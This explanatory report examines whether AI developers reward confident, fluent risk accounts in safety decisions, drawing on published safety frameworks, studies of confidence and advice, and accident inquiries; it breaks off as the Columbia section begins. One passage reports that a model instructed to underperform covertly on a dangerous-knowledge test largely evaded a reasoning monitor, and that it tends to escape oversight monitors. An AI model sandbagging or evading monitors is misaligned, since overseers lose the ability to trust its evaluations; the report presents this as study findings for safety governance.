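# How rewards for confident, fluent accounts shape safety judgments inside AI developers

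## How AI developers reach and write down safety judgments

Companies that build advanced AI models must decide several times in each model's life whether it is safe enough to keep training, use internally or release. Each decision rests on a safety judgment, which is a conclusion about how dangerous the model is or whether its safeguards are sufficient. People use test results as evidence, but they reach the judgment mostly by writing and arguing. Experts draft a report, colleagues comment on it, a committee discusses it and an executive decides. Much of what they write and say takes the form of a risk narrative, which connects separate findings into an account of why the model is or is not dangerous.

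If an AI developer promotes the staff whose accounts sound most confident and read most smoothly, or just listens to them more, its safety judgments could drift towards whatever those people believe. Whether this happens is an open question, and there is little public evidence on promotion inside AI developers. To find out, researchers would first need to know where in the process staff argue for their views.

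Most large AI developers have published the outline of their process in a safety framework, the company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

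### One judgment at OpenAI, from tests to system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need safeguards during development.

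OpenAI staff begin with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level in question. Staff compile the scores, with any notes relevant to interpreting them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If safeguards are necessary, a Safeguards Report describes how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation.

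The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members to renewable one-year terms. The members are internal reviewers, employees who check safety judgments that others in the company have drafted, and they depend on the people they advise for their seats. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation says Paul Christiano, an adviser at the US government's AI standards center, is joining it.

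For Astra, the hardest question was cybersecurity. OpenAI first thought that the model might reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the release, explains why the company concluded that it does. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff distrusted the score because the training data might have contained the answers, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, it then built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

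Even in this case, someone had to make a judgment from the findings. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement describes trials on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI concluded that the evidence as a whole was enough. In the same announcement, OpenAI separately judged that the safeguards were sufficient for release. That judgment depended on how attackers would behave as well as on what the model could do.

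OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, gives mixed results for biology. Astra scored 55.8% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, above the indicative threshold of 31%, and 41.4% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. It exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart. Without those two, one result was above its threshold and one was below. OpenAI decided that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and added that laboratory studies might yet change the conclusion.

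Setting the thresholds involves judgment. The 31% comes from a study of 36 virologists in which the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that up and used it as the 80th percentile. Astra also refused more questions than earlier models, and some scores jumped because OpenAI, to be cautious, counts a refusal as a success. OpenAI attributed the jumps mostly to safety training, not new ability. For the Critical level, it was retiring two of its three older tests and adding three new ones. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the resulting four, so OpenAI ruled that level out. Each of these choices is defensible, but a different writer could have defended others with the same scores.

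### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in force since July 8. The policy's central document is the risk report, which Anthropic produces every three to six months. The report argues for an overall level of risk from the company's models rather than only listing test results. Internal experts draft it, and the company then asks staff for comments on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the decision, the report and the comments. Their approval is needed only when a major part of the case is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that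 other developers' models already pose.

The rewrite also changed what counts as meeting the standard. Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry provide "a strong argument" that, for instance, small teams will not become much more able to cause a catastrophe. It concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. The motive is sensible, since nobody can yet specify the right tests years ahead. But the standard now depends more on the quality of the argument, and so on readers' ability to tell a strong argument from one that only reads well.

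Google DeepMind's current rules are version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026. A designated internal governance body must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update's new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

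Written rules of this kind leave a lot to judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers before the 2026 revisions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and it was unclear who held a veto. How people use that judgment depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention safety gets.

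### Why tests alone do not settle the matter

A test can understate or overstate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might improve them. Contamination, as with ExploitBench, inflates scores. Even an accurate score is only indirect evidence about harm, because a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be unable to help a beginner through months of it.

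Anyone relying on a reassuring test score is now also assuming that the model was trying, because newer models may be able to underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which the model had held back, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not prove that Astra would underperform without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance if the model attempted it.

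Sound results can also support opposite accounts, depending on which result the writer leads with. In tests that tempted a model to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol made the attempt in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra is also better at evading the monitors meant to catch misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports under separate headings that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol and that its "monitorability has decreased". Six days later, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caveat was already true on release day and did not depend on any change in the underlying results.

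The last step is to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and no test can make that judgment. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds relied on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet new laws, describes the decision on a threshold as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In it, OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Anthropic (2026) was more open about the difficulty. When it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it wrote that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

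### Two memos on the same results

An invented case helps separate qualities that readers easily confuse. A company runs four tests of whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Two scores are above the danger threshold and two are below it. Two analysts each write a memo on the results.

Memo A reads, "The model does not give beginners meaningful help. Its laboratory knowledge fails where it matters most, and our filters catch the rest. Risk is low."

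Memo B reads, "We put the chance that the model gives beginners meaningful help at 10 to 30 percent. Two tests suggest that it does and two that it doesn't. Both high scores come from multiple-choice questions, which are easier than bench work, but we had only a week to draw out the model's best performance. A laboratory study with beginners would narrow the range."

Memo A is more fluent, meaning that it is easier to follow and reads more smoothly, whether or not it is accurate. It also has more expressed confidence, which is how sure a speaker or document sounds and can differ from how sure the author is. Memo A's author may privately have the same doubts as memo B's author and have cut them because a manager wanted a clear position.

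A claim is accurate if it is true. If the model really does not help beginners, memo A is accurate, no matter how little evidence supports it.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it can be measured only over many claims. Suppose each analyst writes twenty such memos about twenty models, and four of the models turn out to help beginners. The first analyst sounded almost certain each time that the model would not help and was wrong four times, which is poor calibration because near-certain claims should be wrong perhaps once in a hundred times. The second analyst put the chance that the model would help at about 20% each time, which matched the actual rate. If the company's rule were to add safeguards whenever that chance exceeded 5%, the second analyst's readers would have added them for all twenty models and the first analyst's readers for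 none.

Memo B also falls short of the ideal. An analyst who gives every model the same 20% estimate is well calibrated but hasn't identified the four models to worry about. Writers can also be candid about doubt in smooth prose, since a good editor could make memo B read as well as memo A and keep the range.

### Three claims that can come apart

The worry about rewards for confident, fluent accounts combines three linked claims: confident, articulate people get promoted or noticed more, decision-makers give their accounts more weight, and the resulting safety judgments are worse. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

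Testing whether AI developers promote people for sounding confident would require comparing staff whose past work was about equally good. The claim would gain support if those who sounded surer rose faster or were chosen to present to executives more often, and lose support if promotions followed technical results and the accuracy of earlier judgments. Without such a comparison, examples of articulate senior staff are weak evidence, since articulate people may also be better at the job. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules set out who drafts and who decides, but not how drafters advance.

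Decision-makers could overweight confident accounts even in a company that promotes people fairly. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same findings and probabilities, in polished prose for half of them and rough prose for the rest, and comparing their verdicts. The claim would be weaker if the verdicts did not differ, or if reviewers regularly sent confident drafts back for more evidence. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for deeper research, and Anthropic's staff comments accompany the draft, so an investigator could also use company records to count how often such requests or comments changed a conclusion.

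The hardest claim to establish is that rewarding confident accounts makes safety judgments worse. A clear account may well improve a decision, because readers can see its gaps, and an executive with an hour to spare may get little from forty pages of caveats. Supporting the claim would require evidence that judgments based on confident accounts fail more often than those based on hedged accounts of equally difficult questions. Equal or lower failure rates would count against it. Catastrophes are too rare to provide these rates, so researchers would have to count more frequent errors, such as when outside testers find an ability that the company had ruled out, or when a laboratory study shows that a High rating was unnecessary.

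### Commercial pressure, and fluent alarm

Commercial pressure could also lead a developer to bad safety judgments, even if fluent writing sways no one. It is the main rival explanation for any pattern of overly reassuring judgments. Releases bring in money, and delay lets competitors get ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its own protections stay stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

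The two explanations predict somewhat different errors. Commercial pressure should push errors mostly towards reassurance, especially before a launch or just after a competitor's, even where the drafts are awkward and full of caveats. A reward for fluency should push errors towards whatever the most persuasive people believe, which may be that the danger is great. "Any beginner with this model can build a weapon" is as fluent as anything in memo A, and four mixed tests support it no better than they support that memo. For example, OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, but a confident speaker could easily turn that into a finding that the model does help novices make weapons.

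Commercial pressure and the reward for fluency will often act together, since an executive who wants to release a model may welcome whichever fluent memo favors release. Alarm can also serve commercial interests, because a Critical rating is publicity for a powerful model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, which is evidence against the idea that commercial interests always prevail, though a single delay is weak evidence. The most informative cases would be those in which the two explanations favor different outcomes, such as a polished but poorly supported warning that delayed a profitable release, or a clumsy, heavily hedged draft that executives in a hurry read as permission to proceed.

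## Why confident accounts can win promotion and belief

A company can end up promoting people for sounding sure even if its managers want only accurate judgments. Managers have to decide who is good at assessing risk long before events show who was right, so they judge analysts by what they write and say. Economists have modeled how employees behave when they know this, and psychologists have tested whether listeners believe a confident adviser more than a hesitant one. Because all of this work concerns people outside AI developers, mostly corporate managers, students and freelance programmers, it can explain how a developer might come to reward confidence but can't show that any has.

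### Bold estimates as a sign of ability

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions while others judge how good the manager is at learning. To look like a fast learner, the manager exaggerates any private information early on. Later, the manager becomes too conservative and won't change the investments when new information arrives. Both distortions arise because decisions reveal the manager's competence, and neither depends on a pay scheme that favors or punishes risk.

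This example uses invented numbers to show the logic of the early stage. Two analysts estimate how dangerous a new model is, on a scale where models average 0 with a variance of 1. Each gets a noisy signal from testing. The able analyst runs better tests, so the error variance of their signal is 0.25, while the weaker analyst's is 1. An honest analyst allows for the noise by multiplying the signal by 1/(1 + error variance), which pulls the estimate towards 0. After a signal of 1, the able analyst's honest estimate is 0.8 and the weaker analyst's is 0.5.

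If managers know that both analysts saw a signal of 1, an estimate of 0.5 reveals the weaker analyst, who can hide the difference by saying 0.8. The temptation to exaggerate remains when managers see only the estimate, because able analysts reach bold conclusions more often. Suppose half of all analysts are able and managers take every estimate to be honest. A weaker analyst with a signal of 2 should say 1.0, which would lead managers to put the chance that the analyst is able at 53%. Saying 1.6, as an able analyst would, raises it to 67%. With a signal of 1, exaggerating raises it only from 46% to 50%, so the temptation is greatest when the evidence already looks dramatic.

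This gives the company less accurate estimates. If the weaker analyst always makes estimates as extreme as the able analyst's, the average squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The weaker analyst can overstate either risk or safety. After a signal of −1, which suggests an unusually safe model, the analyst is tempted to say −0.8 when the honest estimate is −0.5.

Managers who know that analysts have an incentive to exaggerate will discount bold estimates, but this doesn't necessarily make analysts honest. Once most analysts exaggerate, one who gives a moderate estimate seems to have little evidence, so honest analysts are at a disadvantage.

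The later reluctance to change course follows from the same numbers. An able analyst's first estimate is usually close to the truth, so a second signal of the same quality should typically move it by only about 0.30, compared with about 0.41 for the weaker analyst's honest estimate. A large change of mind therefore suggests that the first signal was poor, and an analyst who cares about reputation will revise too little. In an AI developer, someone who had called a model safe would have a reason to play down later results that suggested otherwise, as would someone who had raised an alarm before a laboratory study in which beginners got no help from the model.

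Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these predictions. If able people's information improves faster than other people's, changing one's mind can be a sign of ability. In models of professional forecasters, those who compete for a single prize spread their forecasts too far apart, since nobody wins by matching everyone else. Forecasters who want to seem well informed, and whose audience assumes they are honest, instead stay too close to the consensus. A team competing for one senior post might therefore make judgments that are too bold, while a team that mainly wants to avoid looking foolish might stick too closely to what others already think.

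### Agreeing with the boss, and winning by gambling

An analyst can also get ahead by telling a manager what the manager already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm evaluates performance subjectively. A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can compare a report with little except their own view, so a worker who guesses that view looks competent. The firm can't simply remove this incentive, because rewards that depend on a supervisor's assessment also encourage effort. In Prendergast's model, a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

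Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms need not choose between effort and honesty. They show that a worker will both work hard and report truthfully under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract. This result is useful in principle, but a promotion committee that relies on its own discretion is far from offering such a contract.

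A reward for agreeing with executives is easy to mistake for a reward for fluency, because executives will probably find a memo that confirms their beliefs clear and well argued. Cases where people wrote persuasively but disagreed with their managers help distinguish the two. If these people were promoted anyway, their persuasiveness probably helped. If the only persuasive people promoted were those who agreed, conformity is the better explanation, and better writing would not have helped the dissenters.

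*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a board that tries to maximize the firm's value when it chooses a CEO. In the model, the board is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, even though the overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value.

Taking bigger gambles can help someone win promotion even if it doesn't improve their average results. For example, two managers may be equally good on average, but the results of the one who gambles more have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. If the company promotes anyone whose result is more than 2 above the average, the cautious manager is promoted 2.3% of the time and the gambler 15.9% of the time. The gambler also has more disasters, but a board that looks only at the people who qualified for promotion will not see them. Likewise, an analyst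 who takes extreme positions on many models will have a few spectacular correct predictions to cite when seeking promotion, and colleagues may have forgotten the wrong ones.

In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfidence can raise a firm's value up to a point when the CEO is otherwise averse to risk, and boards fire CEOs who are excessively diffident as well as those who are excessively overconfident. But the model also predicts that overconfident CEOs invest too little in producing information. This may be the most worrying prediction for safety work, because a leader who already feels sure has less reason to pay for another month of testing.

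Actual CEO appointments fit the theory only in part. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) reports that firms hiring from inside are more likely to pick a more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were more likely to become CEO where boards were entrenched or busy, perhaps because such boards confused luck with skill. *Who shall succeed?* reports that after an ordinary retirement, boards tended to choose a senior manager as confident or as diffident as the departing CEO. After firing a CEO or during a recession, they tended to choose one who was neither overconfident nor diffident. Boards seem able to avoid overconfident candidates when trouble has made them careful.

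Safety analysts may be harder to judge than chief executives because some of their conclusions may never be tested, such as a judgment that a model would not have helped a beginner build a weapon. A bad acquisition, by contrast, shows up in a company's financial results within a few years.

### How much accuracy a promotion rule can lose

Even if nobody exaggerates or gambles, a promotion rule that gives weight to confidence will promote less accurate people. The following illustration uses invented assumptions, not data from any company. Analysts' accuracy and confidence are unrelated, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The company scores each analyst as *w* times accuracy plus (1 − *w*) times confidence, and promotes the top 10%.

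The top 10% of any standard normal distribution lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. To find how accurate the promoted analysts are, multiply that figure by the correlation between accuracy and the score:

mean accuracy of promoted analysts = 1.755 × *w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

| Weight on accuracy (*w*) | Mean accuracy of promoted analysts | Mean confidence of promoted analysts | Share of them with below-average accuracy |
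|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 50% |

With equal weights, the promoted analysts are still impressive. At *w* = 0.2, their mean accuracy is only at about the 66th percentile of all analysts, and a third of them are less accurate than average, even though accuracy is what the company most needs from them. The group would look outstanding from the outside because its mean confidence is so high.

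Committees don't announce a value of *w*, and the effective weight on accuracy can be much lower than they intend. A committee can estimate accuracy only from a few past judgments, some of which were never resolved. Suppose it means to weight confidence and accuracy equally, but its measure of accuracy contains random error with nine times the variance of accuracy. The mean accuracy of the promoted analysts then falls from 1.24 to 0.53. The committee favors confidence without choosing to, because it can observe confidence in any meeting, while evidence of accuracy takes years to arrive.

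This result depends heavily on the assumption that accuracy and confidence are unrelated. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the promoted analysts would have a mean accuracy of 1.15 even at *w* = 0.2, because confidence would be decent evidence of accuracy. A manager would then be right to consider it.

*Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes*, a working paper, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. In the model, overconfident workers win promotion more often, and those who win it have lower expected ability. Unlike the arithmetic, the model also includes learning. Overconfident workers try harder and learn from the extra work, which eventually makes them more productive, although they can discourage their peers. A company that looked only at ability on the day of promotion would miss both effects.

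### How listeners treat a confident adviser

Experiments on advice have tested whether confidence persuades people when it carries no information about accuracy. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well calibrated estimates, and the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the last two, confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were.

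The preference for confident advisers seems to affect how people judge their past accuracy. Eric Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that people judge a more confident adviser to have been correct more often, "even when that is not the case". This could strongly affect promotion decisions, where a committee may rely on its general sense of who has usually been right.

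Price and Stone called this tendency the confidence heuristic: listeners treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of quality. Confidence appears to affect the speaker's standing in a group as well as whether people believe a claim. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) found that overconfident people gain higher status among their peers, partly because their behavior makes them look competent. Status is a closer proxy for promotion than a student's preference between two fictional advisers, though it is not the same as promotion.

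Other experiments have found that confidence can backfire. In studies by Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie (2007), participants read hypothetical eyewitness testimony and then learned that the witness had made an error. The error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to a hesitant one's. This suggests that people assume speakers are well calibrated until they see a confident speaker get something wrong.

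Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the conflict between these results depended on how easily people could check whether the adviser was right. Earlier studies of naturally occurring confidence could not be used to test this, because the confident advisers were often more accurate, and listeners may have been sensible to trust them. Sah and colleagues therefore assigned confidence and accuracy to their fictional advisers separately.

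Their first study had 184 participants, more than 90% of them students. Each participant guessed the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an adviser who they knew had seen full-body pictures, and could then revise the guess. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and hesitant advisers about 30%. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants found out after each one. Afterwards they rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

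Confident advisers who had been right received a rating of 4.00, compared with 3.67 for hesitant ones. Among advisers who had been wrong, the confident ones received the lower rating, 2.23 compared with 2.84. Confidence made no significant difference to how far participants moved towards the advice. They moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers' estimates and 54% towards those of inaccurate advisers.

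### When checking is hard

In the second study, Sah and colleagues varied how much participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy. They randomly assigned 377 people, again mostly students, to one of three conditions. One group was told after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, another was never told, and the third could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved from their own first guess towards the adviser's estimate, where 1 means they adopted it completely.

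| What participants could learn about accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The truth each time, for free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| The truth, for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers almost completely. The quality of the advice made no difference, since participants had no information about its accuracy. Their ratings of the advisers were more cautious than their behavior. They rated a confident, accurate adviser much lower than people who had seen the results did (3.54 against 4.41), but followed the advice just as closely. If this holds in companies, asking reviewers whether they were skeptical of a confident report may reveal little about how much it influenced them.

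Participants who could pay for feedback bought it only about 22% of the time, and 56% never bought it. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one, so confidence reduced the checking that would have exposed it when it was unjustified. Among people who never paid, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among those who did pay, confidence made no difference. This comparison between people who paid and people who didn't is weaker evidence, as Sah and colleagues acknowledge, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

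Safety judgments at an AI developer are much more like the two conditions with poor feedback. If a reviewer accepts that a model can't help a beginner make a weapon and nothing happens, the reviewer learns almost nothing, since most beginners would never have tried. Getting a better answer may require an expensive laboratory study. Feedback is better on some other questions. If someone reports that outsiders won't get past a safeguard and they do so in the first week, everyone finds out. On this evidence, confidence is likely to carry the most weight in areas such as biology, where claims are slow to test, and less in areas such as cybersecurity, where attackers and outside testers quickly show whether claims are right.

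Feedback may correct listeners more than it corrects speakers. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in a high-stakes tournament and learned each time how they had performed relative to others. The managers kept making overconfident predictions and remembered their past results as better than they had been. Those with rosier memories tended to be more overconfident. A developer that wants its analysts to learn from past judgments probably can't rely on the analysts' own memories of them.

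### Doubt in the speaker's manner and doubt in the estimate

Studies of confidence often conflate how assured the speaker seems with how much certainty the estimate claims. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* Their results suggest that advisers gain from speaking with assurance but not from false precision. People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they did not think less of those who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice.

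Stating uncertainty also seems to have only a small effect on trust in public facts. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed uncertainty in words instead of numbers.

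These results are encouraging for analysts who write reports like memo B in the earlier example. The sentence "We put the chance at 10 to 30 percent, and here is what would narrow it" expresses uncertainty confidently. It may persuade readers much better than a page of "might" and "possibly" that reports the same evidence. If so, part of the apparent reward for confidence is a reward for being definite about how much one knows, which a company would have no reason to discourage.

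*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The result held for financial advice, product performance and sports, though it depended on how certain the situation seemed. An adviser who was less confident on average could also look more expert if their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next.

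Reviewers have reason to distrust someone who is 90% sure about everything, because that person is probably not examining each case. A company with reflective reviewers may therefore already have some protection against bluster. But an ambitious analyst who learns that moderate, varied confidence impresses reviewers can produce it without doing any more work on the evidence. Reviewers will then learn little from the probabilities beyond which numbers the analyst thinks sound good.

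### When anyone can produce a tailored document

These experiments all varied confidence rather than fluency. The best evidence on what readers infer from good writing comes from a job market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and an asking price. The sample covered about 61,000 postings and 2.7 million applications for coding jobs worth $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released midway through that period, in November 2022, and the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals the following April.

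An AI model scored the proposals from 0 to 18 using nine criteria. Five measured how well a proposal fitted the particular job, for instance whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was, and these counted double. The other four measured generic qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. Proposals that freelancers had nearly copied from their earlier applications got no credit for fitting the job.

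Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to value good proposals, since each extra point went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the hired freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. Much of the connection came from effort. Freelancers who spent longer reading the posting and writing the proposal got higher scores and did better work, though the average time was only about a minute and a half. The economist Michael Spence described the general mechanism in 1973, explaining that a signal is informative when it is hard to send but easier for able people.

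When Galdin and Silbert separated the two groups of criteria, they found that employers would pay for freelancers' proposals that fitted the job, but that what they would pay for generic qualities such as polish was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the worry about fluency, because employers with money at stake valued signs that the writer had thought about the task rather than smooth English.

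Then AI tools made those signs easy to produce. Proposals written with the website's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that freelancers had spent longer on scored lower. In the later period, scores no longer predicted which hired freelancers would do well. The time a freelancer had spent on a proposal still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but employers couldn't see it.

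Employers put less value on better proposals than before, but perhaps still too much. A proposal one standard deviation better was worth about $15 to them, down from about $26, even though proposals no longer detectably predicted who would finish the job well. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the later analysis of outcomes covered only 1,659 hires and can't rule out a weak remaining link between proposals and performance.

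Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model the researchers fitted to the earlier data, and nobody has observed such a shift on the website.

Something similar could happen to risk reports. In the past, if a report tied each result to the right threshold and anticipated the obvious objections, that was evidence that its author had worked through the material. Careful readers rely most on these features, but an AI tool can now produce them from a table of scores, so a reviewer may credit an analyst with thinking the analyst didn't do.

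A company has safeguards that the freelance market lacked. Colleagues know one another's past work and can ask an author to defend a claim in person, whereas more than 99.9% of the freelance applications came from people who had never worked for the employer. But if managers can learn less about authors from their documents, they may start to rely more on meetings and presentations, where a confident manner probably matters more than it does in writing. Prose that is easy to produce could therefore increase the reward for confidence even as it reduces the reward for good writing.

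### What should hold for expert reviewers

Reviewing a virology assessment is very different from guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. An expert reviewer knows the subject, can ask for the underlying data and has a professional reason to find fault. But reviewers may have several long reports to read before a release, and some of the authors may outrank them.

Feedback should matter for expert reviewers too, because even an expert can't use a track record without learning which past judgments were right. Experts can also check a claim by following the reasoning, so confidence should influence them more when a report falls outside their specialty. A security engineer on a review panel is well placed to challenge a report on cyberattacks but may be no better placed than a student to challenge one on biological viruses.

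The tendency to check confident advisers less will probably carry over too. People with limited time have to choose which claims to question, and doubts stated in a report show them where to start. But participants in the weight-guessing study had seen less than their adviser and had little at stake, which would have made them readier to follow. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that reviewers in an AI developer also move 93% of the way towards whoever sounds sure.

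These studies leave some questions about expert reviewers open. Sah and colleagues' advisers gave one number at a time, while a risk report makes dozens of claims with different degrees of support, and a reviewer may form a single impression of the whole document. Their participants also worked alone. Discussion could expose a weak claim, or it could let the most confident person decide the outcome. The freelance data separate polish from substance, but they come from employers choosing whom to hire, so they don't show whether polished prose makes an expert more likely to accept a conclusion about danger.

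It is also unclear whether confident warnings persuade as well as confident reassurance. In the weight-guessing study, the wrong advisers guessed both too high and too low, and their mistakes put nobody in danger. A safety review panel might accept a weak warning because ignoring a true one would be so harmful, or resist a strong one because it would delay a release.

Feedback would also expose false reassurances more readily than false alarms. An incident can show that a reassurance was wrong. But if a false alarm leads the company to add safeguards, the absence of harm doesn't show whether the alarm was justified, so the person who raised it keeps their reputation. Reviewers could therefore learn to distrust people who are too reassuring while continuing to believe people who are too alarmed. Where incidents are rare, they may not learn to distrust either group.

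## How polished safety documents hid doubt in spaceflight and aviation

Accident inquiries can sometimes show what happens to a doubt as it moves through a large organization, because investigators get to read the e-mails, slides and drafts that organizations normally keep private. Experiments on advice can't show this. Investigators read such records after the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. In all three cases staff had left some record of doubt, and the people in charge relied on a more reassuring account. The reports are evidence on whether decision-makers trust confident accounts too much and whether safety judgments suffer, but they provide little evidence about careers because the investigators did not study who got promoted.

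### Columbia: from a 40-minute briefing to three minutes

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in the heat-resistant panels along its front edge. When the shuttle reentered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. All seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the days in between, often hour by hour.

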